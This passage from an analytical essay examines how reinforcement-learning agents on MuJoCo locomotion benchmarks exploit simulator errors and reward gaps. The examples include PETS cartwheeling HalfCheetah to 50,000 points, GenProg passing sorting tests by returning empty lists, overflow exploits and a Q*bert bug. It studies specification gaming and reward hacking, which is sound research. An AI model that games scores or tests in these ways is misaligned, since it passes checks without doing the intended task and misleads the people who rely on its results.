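Every step therefore creates a little energy from nothing. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a limb that swings once a second grows by about 48% each second, and that of a limb that swings twice a second grows almost fivefold. This favors fast movement. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulations produced creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

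MuJoCo's default method, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. This removes the steady gain in the spring example. The method is still an approximation, and contacts that begin or end within a step are particularly hard to approximate.

When Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, their simulator saved computing time by using larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution pared the bodies down to a few cells. The steps were then so large that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that corrected this threw them upward. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

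Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, quote Sims's warning that such energy leaks "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". They note that smaller time steps are more stable but require more computation, so every designer has to compromise. People can't play these tasks, so designers can't rely on human players to find cheats, as the makers of the Atari benchmark could. Tassa and colleagues instead ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the design until they were satisfied that nobody could exploit the physics.

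### A smaller time step or another simulator

A user can test a single gait by keeping the same controller, shrinking the time step and checking whether the return drops. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* gives the interval between actions as the physics time step multiplied by a setting called frame_skip. For HalfCheetah this is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 seconds. With a time step of 0.001 and a frame_skip of 50, the controller still acts every 0.05 seconds, but the simulator calculates the movement in steps a tenth as long. In the spring example, the same change cuts the false energy gain from 48% to 4% a second.

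In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov used a more careful version of this idea to compare physics engines. They took a run with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond as the reference and measured how far runs with larger steps deviated from it. They compared only short stretches, because once two simulations have drifted apart, further differences may be physically correct.

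A controller can fail at a smaller simulation timestep just because it is overfitted to the original dynamics, even if its movement is physically possible. An ordinary gait can be put through the same test for comparison. If both gaits collapse, the test reveals little about the odd one. Retraining at the smaller timestep would then show whether the odd movement is still possible.

A smaller timestep removes only the errors from dividing time into steps. MuJoCo's soft floor is part of its equations, so it stays soft at any timestep. Testing whether a gait depends on that softness requires a simulator with a different contact model or a real robot.

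Erez and colleagues ran the same bodies in five engines, and their findings show how a second simulator can mislead. Engines made for games trade accuracy for stability, for example by adding artificial damping. At the time, Havok and PhysX left out Coriolis forces, which matter when linked parts rotate quickly. A cartwheel that failed in one of them might still have been physically possible. Agreement between engines is more informative. Erez and colleagues mention that the walking controller SIMBICON was so robust that an earlier study found no significant differences between four engines.

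### The walker that hooks its legs together

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) shows a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The example comes from Code Bullet's 2019 video *AI Learns to Walk*.

Krakovna and colleagues classify the slide as exploiting a simulator bug, but they don't say which calculation went wrong. The slide could come from how the program approximates friction, from the contact between the two legs, or from a coding mistake. If it stopped at a smaller time step, the cause would be the integration. If it continued at every step size but stopped in another engine, the next things to check would be the contact model and the code.

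They argue that the bug matters less than the "failure of abstraction" behind it, in which the designer relied on false assumptions about the simulated physics. They compare this to a traffic system whose designer assumes that the routing software has no security holes. In both cases, the optimizer works on the system that is actually running, which differs from the task as the designer described it.

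### Errors in the code and in the numbers

The soft robots' simulator worked as designed, although the design was too coarse. Other simulators don't do what their developers intended. When Sims evolved jumpers, a bug in his collision code launched creatures into the air if they knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way. Changing the time step would not have fixed this bug.

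Optimizers can also exploit numerical overflow. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and was sometimes recorded as zero. Because the scoring penalized high forces on the plane and pilot, a force of zero received full marks.

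The error can also be in the reward. Humanoid-v4, for example, was missing its contact cost, so a humanoid could land hard without penalty. Recomputing the reward from the recorded movement with the published formula can catch such errors.

The simulator has some built-in checks on the physics. MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter explains that the program checks positions, velocities and accelerations at every step, and resets the simulation if any value is invalid or too large. It also counts warnings and can report the body's kinetic and potential energy. Rising energy usually accompanies instability.

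This suggests another test. A fixed floor can't supply energy, so the body should never have more energy than it started with plus the work done by its motors:

E(t) ≤ E(0) + ∫ τ·ω dt,

where τ stands for the motor torques and ω for the speeds of the joints. A clear surplus means that the simulator created energy. The test can catch a gait that draws on such a surplus long before any number overflows, and it needs no second engine.

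### How PETS learned to cartwheel

In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Rajan and colleagues studied what happens when a program, instead of a human expert, chooses the settings of PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a learning algorithm.

PETS is a form of model predictive control whose model is several neural networks trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. To choose an action, it draws a few hundred random sequences of actions, uses the networks to predict the reward from each, and draws new sequences that resemble the best ones. After several rounds it acts and then replans. By default it plans 30 actions ahead, which is 1.5 seconds on HalfCheetah. The controller is therefore the networks and the planner together. PETS retrains the networks after every episode, adding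 the new data, and one run lasts 300 episodes.

One group of settings governs how the networks train, such as how large each correction is and how often they go through the data. The other governs the planner, including how many sequences it draws and how far ahead it looks. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned one group at a time and left the other at values an expert chose.

One of the tuning methods, population-based training (PBT), ran 40 copies of PETS side by side with different settings. Every five episodes, it replaced the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, including their networks and recorded data. It then altered the duplicated settings slightly or, in a quarter of cases, drew new ones. Good settings spread through the population and could change during training.

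When population-based training (PBT) tuned the network training, the best five copies reached an average return of around 50,000 on HalfCheetah. Some cheetahs had stopped running and were cartwheeling continuously. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that stumbling and flipping over can turn into a cartwheel, and that a chain of cartwheels builds up much more speed than running.

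At 20 points per metre, a return of 50,000 means the cheetah travelled 2,500 to 2,530 metres in 50 seconds, depending on the control cost. Its average speed was just over 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. The cheetah starts almost at rest, so its top speed must have been higher. If it had accelerated evenly, it would have finished at about 100 metres per second.

Some cheetahs became so fast that the simulator failed with an overflow error. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a learning curve once a third of the population had failed this way. Lambert and colleagues give an example of the simulator's warning, issued after 40.42 simulated seconds, when an acceleration had become infinite, undefined or huge. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide to robot simulators, lists large joint forces, a large time step and severe collisions between parts of the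 same body as possible causes. All three could plausibly occur when a cheetah tumbles at high speed.

### Which part of the cartwheel is a bug

The designers probably didn't foresee cartwheeling, but the environment permits it. The reward doesn't depend on posture, and a body can roll without breaking any law of physics. The Farama Foundation's description doesn't limit speed either. It includes no air resistance, and the motors can apply the same torque however fast the joints turn, whereas a real motor weakens at high speed.

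The overflow is a numerical error, but it is unlikely to be the source of the points. In these experiments it ended training for the affected copy. With the automatic reset described in MuJoCo's manual, it would lower the score, because the cheetah would jump back to its starting position and the reward formula would treat the jump as backward movement. After 2,000 metres, the cheetah would lose 40,000 points, all that it had earned for distance.

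The speed before the overflow is harder to judge. At 50 metres per second, the cheetah travels half a metre in each physics step and 2.5 metres between actions. A wheel with a radius of half a metre would turn 57 degrees per physics step at that speed. The simulator would calculate only about six positions per turn, and the controller would act little more than once. With steps this coarse, a limb could sink deep into the floor before the simulator detected the contact, as happened with the soft robots, and the correction could push the cheetah forward.

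Zhang and colleagues themselves describe a bug in the environment that lets the forward speed rise to infinity. They don't report a run with a smaller time step, so readers can't tell how many of the 50,000 points depend on approximation errors. If the return stayed the same at a step of 0.001 seconds, the simulated physics would permit the cartwheel at full speed. If it fell to 20,000, most of the original score would have come from approximation errors, but rolling would still score higher than running.

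### Why backtracking kept the cheetah running

Tuning the planner's settings gave a different result. Under ordinary PBT, a few copies learned to roll and raised the average of the best five, but it stayed well below 50,000. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant with backtracking, which keeps a record of the best copies from any earlier stage of training and periodically replaces poor performers with copies from that record. They expected this to reduce the sudden drops in score common in reinforcement learning.

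With backtracking, the cheetahs never learned to roll. The whole population reliably learned to run fast, and most copies finished with a return of around 10,000, or about 10 metres per second. The return was lower, but the gait was much closer to the running that the name HalfCheetah suggests.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that to get from running to rolling, a cheetah first has to stumble and fall, which lowers its score. Backtracking replaces the stumbling cheetah with an earlier one that ran well, so the search never reaches the roll. Ordinary PBT also removes the bottom fifth of cheetahs, but one that stumbles and stays above that cutoff can survive long enough to discover the roll and be duplicated.

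Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained 40 copies that differed only in planning horizon. Copies with a short horizon did well in the first ten episodes but never learned the gaits with higher returns. A short horizon would include the reward lost in a fall but not the speed gained afterward. The backtracking variant also shortened its planning horizon over time, which may have made the roll even harder to find.

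But backtracking can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also used random search on the planner, which tries 40 fixed settings and copies nothing between them, and it too ended mostly around 10,000. The roll may be rare, and PBT may make it common by spreading it. When the researchers tuned the networks' training but stopped PBT from copying the recorded data, performance fell by 75%. From 50,000, that leaves about 12,500, not much more than a fast run.

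In Irpan's example, the search got stuck on an odd gait although running would probably have earned more reward. With backtracking, the search instead settled on running, which earned less than an odd gait. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm stays closer to it. Backtracking was meant to make training steadier, and it was enough to keep the cheetah on its feet.

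## The argument that an odd gait is a legitimate result

By return, a cheetah that cartwheels to 50,000 points beats one that runs to 10,000. The case for accepting that ranking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The problem that a learning algorithm faces is the reward and environment as coded.
2. The benchmark exists to compare algorithms on that problem.
3. On that problem, nothing but return ranks one policy above another.
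4. So a higher return is a better result, whatever the gait.

"Better result" here means better for the algorithm that produced the policy. Someone can accept all four lines and still think the cartwheel would be useless on a robot.

### Two verdicts on the same behaviour

Krakovna and colleagues support this argument with the example of a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

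They write that specification gaming is "a good sign" for someone developing learning algorithms, because the agent found a new way to reach its objective. Such a developer wants agents that achieve whatever objective they are given, and uses a task such as an Atari game to test whether an algorithm can solve hard problems. Whether the agent used a loophole is unimportant for that purpose. The same ingenuity is a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks.

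Their diagram divides the work of building an aligned agent, one that achieves what its designers intended, into algorithm design and reward design. It labels specification gaming "valid" for algorithm design, which aims at agents that earn high reward, and "problematic" for reward design, which aims at reward functions that capture the intended outcome. The flipped block is therefore evidence of a successful algorithm with a badly designed reward.

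Under this division, PETS and its tuner get credit for the cartwheel on HalfCheetah, and any blame goes to the designers of the environment. The division also applies to simulator errors, because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task.

The premises support the conclusion that loopholes are unimportant, so a cheetah that rolls to 12,000 points and one that runs to 12,000 reflect equally well on their algorithms. Counting the roll as a good sign also requires the assumption that loopholes are hard to find, and often they aren't. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a gap in the score is often simpler for evolution than doing what the experimenter wanted. One of their examples is GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers gave it a broken sorting routine and tests that checked whether the output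 was in order. GenProg passed the tests by making the routine return an empty list every time.

The cartwheel is better evidence of a strong search than the empty list, because a cheetah must stumble and score lower for a while before rolling raises its score.

### A reward for what, not how

The argument also draws on a convention in reinforcement learning that the reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces. If captures also earned reward, the program might learn to take many pieces and lose the game.

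By this standard, HalfCheetah has a good reward because it leaves the gait to the optimizer. A bonus for keeping the paws down would be like a reward for captures, because it would build in the designer's guess about how to go fast, which would be wrong in this simulator.

But the convention also requires that maximizing the reward bring about what the designer wants, and it can't settle whether running is part of the goal or only a means to it. Swimming has events of both kinds. In freestyle, swimmers may use any stroke, and nearly all choose the front crawl because it is the fastest. In breaststroke, the stroke is part of the task, and judges disqualify anyone who switches to the crawl. HalfCheetah's code sets up a freestyle event, but the instruction to run in its documentation sounds more like breaststroke.

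### What the researchers made of the cartwheel

Zhang and colleagues presented the cartwheel as a success. They list among their contributions that automatic tuning can outperform human experts, and that in one experiment it produced an agent "so successful" that it broke the simulator. Lambert and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet explored the full potential of existing agents, and that current algorithms could perform much better than expected.

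In the same article, they criticize the field's reliance on MuJoCo scores as a substitute for the real-world performance people want. They write that this reliance had left progress "vulnerable to being gamed". They call for new simulators and harder tasks closer to real applications.

The two statements are compatible if "potential" means potential return, because PETS could score far higher than anyone had thought and such scores could still be poor evidence about robots. If "potential" means the ability to control a body or solve other problems, the statements conflict, because the evidence for that ability is a score on the benchmark they consider open to gaming.

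Lambert puts more weight on the environment in his own essays. In the Interconnects essay on exploitation, he writes that researchers are proud when a computer does anything that solves the task, and that this excitement can obscure how hard it would be to deploy a system that behaves so strangely. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, he uses the cartwheel as an example of over-optimization, which happens when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from. He blames brittle environments and unrealistic tasks for over-optimization in simulated control, and recalls that researchers couldn't trust the resulting agents to generalize to new tasks.

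In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book about training language models, Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task, while an over-optimized model really has improved on the metric, but the metric "was never quite right". A defender of the cartwheel can accept this description, since it treats the score as real and puts the fault in the metric rather than the algorithm.

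### Whether "run" is part of the problem

A learner on HalfCheetah receives only numbers, with no instruction to run, so an odd gait doesn't violate any instruction it was given. For PETS, the claim that the code defines the whole task is hard to dispute.

The argument is less convincing for the people who publish and read the scores. Zhang and colleagues write that the agent has to control the cheetah so that it "runs as fast as possible to the right", and they expected the agent to learn to move right, then walk, and finally run. The Farama Foundation describes the goal in nearly the same words. A reader who knows the task from these descriptions will take a high score as evidence of fast running.

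*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a reasoning-driven search that raised the return on HalfCheetah from 3,512 to 7,622 by changing the network sizes, the learning rate, the amount of early exploration and other settings. The notes from the search are in English and mention about 69 failed experiments. In them, a change counts as a success if the return goes up. But someone could also tell an optimizer that works with written notes that the cheetah has to run, and a cartwheel would then violate an instruction.

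The code also contains a standard by which the cartwheel is no better than a run. *DrS* (2024), a paper on learning reusable rewards, notes that HalfCheetah has a predefined reward threshold of 4,800 for judging whether an agent has completed the task. The paper counts every episode above that threshold as a success, so a return of 50,000 is no more successful than one of 5,000.

The threshold corresponds to an average speed of 4.8 to 5.4 metres per second, which a real four-legged robot can match. The RAI Institute's *Spot Speeds Up* (2025) reports that the robot Spot ran at 5.2 metres per second using learned policies, more than three times its default top speed. Researchers who keep ranking algorithms that score far above 4,800 points have decided that more speed is always better, which is consistent with the reward function but not with the threshold.

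### Skill or luck

Ranking by return can work well for comparing optimizers. *ALMAB-DC* (2026) uses HalfCheetah to compare six ways of choosing a learning algorithm's settings, with a budget of 50 for each. Across 2,000 repetitions, the best method reached an average return of 9,602 (standard deviation 84) and the worst reached 6,370 (standard deviation 157). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and interpreting it doesn't require knowing how the cheetah moved.

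A rare exploit with a huge return makes comparisons much less reliable. Suppose an algorithm usually produces a running cheetah with 10,000 points, but with probability p a training run discovers the roll and ends at 50,000. The expected return is

(1 − p) × 10,000 + p × 50,000 = 10,000 + 40,000p.

With p = 0.1 this is 14,000, which beats an algorithm that reaches 13,000 every time and never rolls. A higher p is a real property of an algorithm, so a comparison over thousands of runs would measure something. But over five runs, the algorithm has a 59% chance of never finding the roll. If two researchers each test it with five runs, there is a 48% chance that exactly one will see a roll and report an average at least 8,000 points higher than the other's.

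Selective reporting makes this worse. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the original results for Soft Actor-Critic. The new results were closer to the published ones when the researchers kept only the best five of 30 runs for each algorithm. They call this bad practice and did it only to reproduce the results. In the example above, if three of 30 cheetahs roll, the average for all 30 is 14,000 points, but the average for the best five is 34,000.

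The PETS experiments suggest that both skill and luck played a part. Zhang and colleagues retrained PETS five times with the best settings from each tuning method. Population-based training had led during the search, but on HalfCheetah its schedules did worse in the reruns than the fixed settings from random search and from Hyperband, a method that stops weak settings early. The schedules had apparently suited the particular runs that produced them. Still, some of the reruns also ended in the overflow error, so the high speeds were not a one-time accident.

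An exploit that can be repeated indefinitely makes the size of the score meaningless. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm from the University of Freiburg that played the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blinked, the game stayed on the same level and the points kept coming. It scored nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000, and stopped only because the benchmark limited the number of frames. Doubling the limit would have roughly doubled the score. The algorithm did find a bug that even the game's original developers hadn't known about, but the 40-fold increase mostly reflects the frame limit.

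### When one return swamps an average

Ranking policies on one task doesn't yet provide a way to rank algorithms across several. In the reruns by Zhang and colleagues, the best returns were around 50,000 on HalfCheetah and 1,400 on Hopper. They plotted the tasks separately. Averaging the two returns would give 25,700, with less than 3% of it from Hopper. Doubling the Hopper return would raise the average only as much as a 2.8% improvement on HalfCheetah.

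Averaging scores across tasks requires deciding how much a point on each task is worth, and the argument gives no basis for that choice. If the designers had multiplied every HalfCheetah reward by ten, policies would rank the same on HalfCheetah, but a different algorithm might have the best average across tasks.

Dividing each return by that of a reference algorithm puts the tasks on a common scale but does not remove the effect of an exploit. If an algorithm matches the reference on four tasks and earns five times as much on a fifth by cartwheeling, its mean is 1.8 and its median is 1. Reporting the median, or capping the rewards as the Control Suite does, gives the extra points from the cartwheel less weight, but the researcher has to justify either choice by something other than the return.

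### Fixing the bug

Defenders of the cartwheel argue that if the environment contains a bug, its maintainers can fix it and everyone can rerun their algorithms on what is now a different problem. They say the old scores remain correct for the old problem.

According to the Farama Foundation, Gymnasium's two-legged Walker2d had a friction of 0.9 on its right foot and 1.9 on its left until v5 set both to 1.9. A gait that depended on the more slippery right foot may have stopped being a good solution with that change.

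Individual researchers change tasks as well. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) describes a HalfCheetah that tended to turn upside down as its speed increased. The researchers gave the body's inclination more weight in the reward and ended the episode once the body tilted more than 90 degrees either way, so a cartwheel would end the episode. These changes let their planner solve the task, but scores on this version aren't comparable with scores on the standard HalfCheetah.

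The reply includes two concessions. First, the code isn't the whole problem for the people who maintain it, because they can recognize a bug only by comparing the code with what they intended. Second, the winning algorithm was better on one version of the task and may not be better on the next. This is a real possibility, since Voelcker and colleagues found the different Hopper environments unrepresentative even of each other.

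The algorithm may have done well even if the reply is right, and finding the bug can be valuable in itself. Lehman and colleagues write that Feldt's aircraft-braking experiment, in which evolution exploited an overflow, led to ideas for using evolutionary search to test software.

But one fix may not be enough. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They patched the model, and the next results violated another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

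### Whether an unnatural gait is worse

A strange solution can also be an excellent one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a pivotal move that surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with Move 37 at one end, where the specification is correct, and the flipped Lego block at the other. They admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

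Go is an easy case because its rules define winning, and winning is all a player wants from a move. The comparison with Go can't settle whether the cartwheel is a legitimate result. The cartwheel resembles Move 37 if speed was all that anyone wanted, but it resembles the flipped block if they wanted a cheetah that runs.

Lehman and colleagues classify two cases differently, which shows how much depends on what the researchers wanted. They list Sims's toppling creatures under misspecified scores and a six-legged robot under legitimate solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted the robot to have a large repertoire of gaits so that it could keep walking with a broken leg. They ran a search in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk with all six feet touching the ground 0% of the time,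 but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The toppling and the elbow-walking both surprised the researchers, and both satisfied the scoring rules as written. But Sims wanted creatures that propelled themselves, whereas Cully and colleagues wanted variety.

Appearance is a poor guide to quality on real robots too. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to reach a light. A known solution is to steer towards it with slight turns, but some robots backed into the light and others spun towards it. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, was less affected by differences between robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. Popular Science's *Machine learning helped MIT's cheetah robot break its own speed record* describes the gait of the four-legged Mini Cheetah as "comically ungraceful"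 and credits it for the robot's speed.

The spinning robots and the Mini Cheetah moved with real motors on real floors. The cartwheel reached its speed in a simulator with idealized motors and time steps too coarse for motion that fast. Those flaws are a better reason to distrust the result than the cartwheel's appearance.

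## The argument that an odd gait reveals a benchmark defect

Someone can credit PETS with 50,000 points on HalfCheetah and still learn nothing from them about running. The argument against the benchmark begins with what people want from a score:

1. People want benchmark scores as evidence about something beyond the benchmark.
2. For the locomotion tasks, that something is the control of legged bodies.
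3. A gait whose return depends on a simulator approximation or a gap in the reward is no evidence of such control.
4. So a benchmark that gives high scores to such gaits is defective for that use.

If the argument is correct, the benchmark is defective only as a test of controllers. The cartwheel could still be a good result for PETS as an algorithm, since that depends on how well PETS searched.

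### What people want the scores for

Voelcker and colleagues borrow from performance engineering, a field with its own research on benchmarking, the requirements that a benchmark be relevant to the behaviour of interest, reproducible, fair, verifiable and easy to use. Public code and a short reward formula help with most of these, but relevance depends on what a reader wants to know.

The early papers on the locomotion tasks were about control. Duan and colleagues built their suite because researchers found it hard to quantify progress in continuous control without a common benchmark. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of their 2018 paper, Mania, Guy and Recht start from physical systems. They write that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of how the body moves, aims to offer off-the-shelf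 ways of controlling such systems. At the time, it had not done so outside research demonstrations.

These aims extend beyond legged locomotion, so a defender might reject the second premise and treat the humanoid as a stand-in for physical systems in general. But this reply doesn't justify a gait that depends on a soft simulated floor, because aircraft and chemical plants have no such floor either.

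A better reply is that researchers often need a simulator only to check their methods. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), Nan Jiang recalls suggesting a simulator for a project on optimizing a wireless network. A collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of the beams would be a huge project in itself. The collaborator had in mind a "digital twin", accurate enough for a policy trained in it to work on the real network. Jiang wanted a crude sandbox for checking that the data collection, the learning algorithm and the evaluation were sound, and did not plan to use the resulting policy.

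HalfCheetah is good enough for Jiang's check, even if the cheetah cartwheels. But the check needs only a modest score, and researchers who report that one algorithm reaches 11,000 points and another 10,000 are using the benchmark for more than this check.

### From one bad gait to a bad benchmark

The step from the third premise to the conclusion needs more support, because a useful test can let some bad candidates through. What matters is how often good and bad controllers get high scores. Let C mean that a controller is competent, so that it copes with small changes to the floor and the body, and let H mean that it scores above some threshold. By Bayes' rule,

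odds of C after seeing H = odds of C before × P(H | C) / P(H | not C).

Suppose that 80% of competent controllers and 8% of incompetent ones pass the threshold. If the odds that a controller is competent were even before the test, a pass raises them to ten to one. If 80% of both groups pass, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

A single exploit gait proves only that a policy can score high without competent locomotion. To show that the benchmark is defective, a critic also has to show that such gaits are common among high scorers. The PETS experiments come close to this on HalfCheetah, where running earned around 10,000 points and cartwheeling around 50,000, so a score near the top of that range is evidence that the policy is not running.

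### Four humanoids above 6,000 points

The best-known version of the argument dates from 2018. When Mania and colleagues ran their random search on the humanoid with 100 random seeds, they found many distinct gaits. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, and others walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

Recht showed four gaits that scored above 6,000 points, a threshold a humanoid can reach at a slow walk, and wrote that none looked particularly realistic. The best policy scored 11,600, higher than any score he had seen reported. He called its gait "very goofy" and thought it might not work in reality.

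In his survey, Recht concludes that the benchmarks seem to be "more about taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" than about learning to walk sensibly. His reason is that MuJoCo smooths contact, although the abrupt change in forces when a foot lands is much of what makes walking hard to control. Mania and colleagues are more cautious, calling it an "uncomfortable conclusion" that the field's evaluation methods couldn't establish whether new algorithms were solving the problems under study.

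The evidence fits the cautious version better. The gaits looked strange and a very simple method found them, but neither fact suggests that they relied on the simulator's approximations. People can hop on one leg and walk backwards, so those gaits may not depend on the soft floor. Simple controllers can also work outside simulation. The oscillators that Raffin and colleagues tested were much simpler than their neural network, and made the real robot walk nine times faster. To show that approximations produced the scores, someone would have to rerun the humanoid gaits with a smaller time step or another contact model.

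Recht also compares these gaits with those produced by receding-horizon control, the planning method that the tasks were originally meant to test. He thinks this method produces worse walking than slow offline computation can, but much better-looking walking than popular reinforcement learning methods usually find. A cruder version of receding-horizon control from 2013 could make a simulated humanoid climb into a vehicle.

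This comparison counts against blaming the simulator alone, since the planner's humanoid also moved in a simulation with approximate contacts. But it doesn't show that planning is the better method, because the better gaits may come from the planner's cost functions, which included terms for posture or a target speed that Gym's rewards lack.

### A benchmark without legs

As an alternative, Recht proposes the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The next state is a linear function of the current state x and the action u, apart from some noise:

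xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ.

The cost is quadratic in the state and the action. The learner doesn't know the matrices A and B, but the experimenter can use them to calculate the best possible controller and measure how far a learned one falls short.

The experimenter can also check a controller without using its score. A controller of the form u = Kx keeps the system stable only if every eigenvalue of A + BK is smaller than 1 in magnitude. Recht applied this check to a toy model of a data centre with three heat sources. One common approach, which fits a model to the data and then treats that model as exact, often produced controllers that failed to keep the temperatures stable.

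By the second premise, this benchmark is no more relevant than HalfCheetah, because a good score on it is not evidence about legged locomotion. This benchmark's advantages are that its optimum is known and that it tests the controller directly.

### Recht's later writing on simulators

Recht has since put less weight on accuracy for its own sake. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht (2026) repeats a warning from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs for model errors, that training on a simulator often means fitting quirks the real world doesn't have. But he adds that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, and mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car did just as well as a more accurate one. He argues that a model has to be right in certain places, and that engineers usually can't tell in advance which ones.

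If he is right, MuJoCo's scores can be informative even though it approximates contact. The critic has to show that the approximation matters for the gait in question.

Recht (2026) writes in *At least it's an ethos?* that if the goal is literally to minimize a cost, the result is "cheap, fragile garbage". Engineers have to write everything they care about into the cost, the constraints or the heuristics that find the solution. Gym's Humanoid reward covers speed, staying up, effort and hard impacts, but not which way the body faces or how many legs it uses. Neither post discusses the locomotion benchmarks, but Recht's point about costs explains the humanoid gaits without assuming any error in the simulator.

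### One reward, two algorithms

Better evidence about rewards comes from *FastTD3*, in which Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for a simulated version of the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot. They used MuJoCo Playground, a suite that can run thousands of simulations in parallel.

Seo and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice for robots, discards the current policy's experience after learning from it. FastTD3 stores experience and reuses it, drawing 32,768 stored steps for each update. With the same reward, the two algorithms produced notably different gaits. Seo and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had tuned the reward for PPO, so they wrote a version for FastTD3 with stronger penalties and trained both algorithms on that as well.

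| | PPO | FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward tuned for PPO** | Natural walk | Abrupt arm movements, not deployable |
| **Reward tuned for FastTD3** | Slow to train, walks too slowly to deploy | Smooth, stable walk |

Seo and colleagues conclude that episode return, the standard metric, may not capture how useful a policy is in practice. Their own benchmark results are an example. They report that FastTD3 trains humanoid walking faster than PPO in MuJoCo Playground when both use the reward tuned for PPO. A reader who saw only the learning curves would prefer FastTD3 without knowing that this reward had given the G1 a gait unfit for the robot.

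The abrupt arm movements may have received more reward than a natural walk, in which case the reward has a gap that FastTD3 exploited and PPO did not. Or they may have received less, and FastTD3 was stuck on a poor solution, like Irpan's cheetah on its back. The two policies' returns under the same reward would help show which explanation is right, but Seo and colleagues compared the gaits by eye.

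The experiment also covers only one robot, and "undeployable" is a judgment from watching a simulation. Seo and colleagues hypothesize that different algorithms may need different rewards, but they did not test this against other explanations. One alternative is that the random noise FastTD3 adds to its actions during training may have affected the arms. They used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, but later found that no more than 0.05 worked best. The four conditions can't separate the effect of this noise from that of the algorithm itself.

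### A reward that worked for three algorithms

A follow-up from the same year suggests that different algorithms don't need different rewards. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) set out to use nearly the same reward for PPO, FastTD3 and a third algorithm, FastSAC, on two robots. This reward has fewer than ten terms, whereas rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20.

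The main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Other terms encourage it to stay up, lift its feet to a certain height, keep its torso upright, avoid extreme poses, keep its feet parallel and uncrossed, and change its motor commands smoothly. The episode ends if anything other than a foot touches the ground. The penalties start small and grow as the robot manages longer episodes.

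Training also included the disturbances that the standard benchmarks leave out. The researchers varied the friction and the robot's mass, delayed its actions, put it on rough ground and pushed it every few seconds. PPO struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds, but the other two algorithms learned to handle them.

This reward specifies how to walk in much more detail than Gym's rewards do, even though Seo and colleagues say they didn't want to enforce a particular style. Like the cost function for the 2011 hopper, it also rewards a certain speed rather than the highest possible one, so a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second gains nothing from a gait that reaches 5.

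Robots have since walked with policies trained in this way. Seo and colleagues transferred a FastTD3 policy from MuJoCo Playground to a real Booster T1 humanoid, with its arms and waist fixed. *FastDSAC* (2026) describes a real G1 walking under joystick control with a policy trained by another algorithm that reuses stored experience. A simulator with approximate contacts can therefore produce useful controllers. Recht's 2018 charge is more convincing against Gym's benchmarks than against MuJoCo itself, because the benchmarks combine such contacts with almost no disturbances and a reward of only a few terms.

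### Scoring well without walking

The FastTD3 comparison does not show whether an odd gait comes from the reward or from the way an algorithm learns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) separates these two causes. It tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. The benchmark's own reward is hidden from the language model and used only to score the policies and, in some systems, to guide the revisions.

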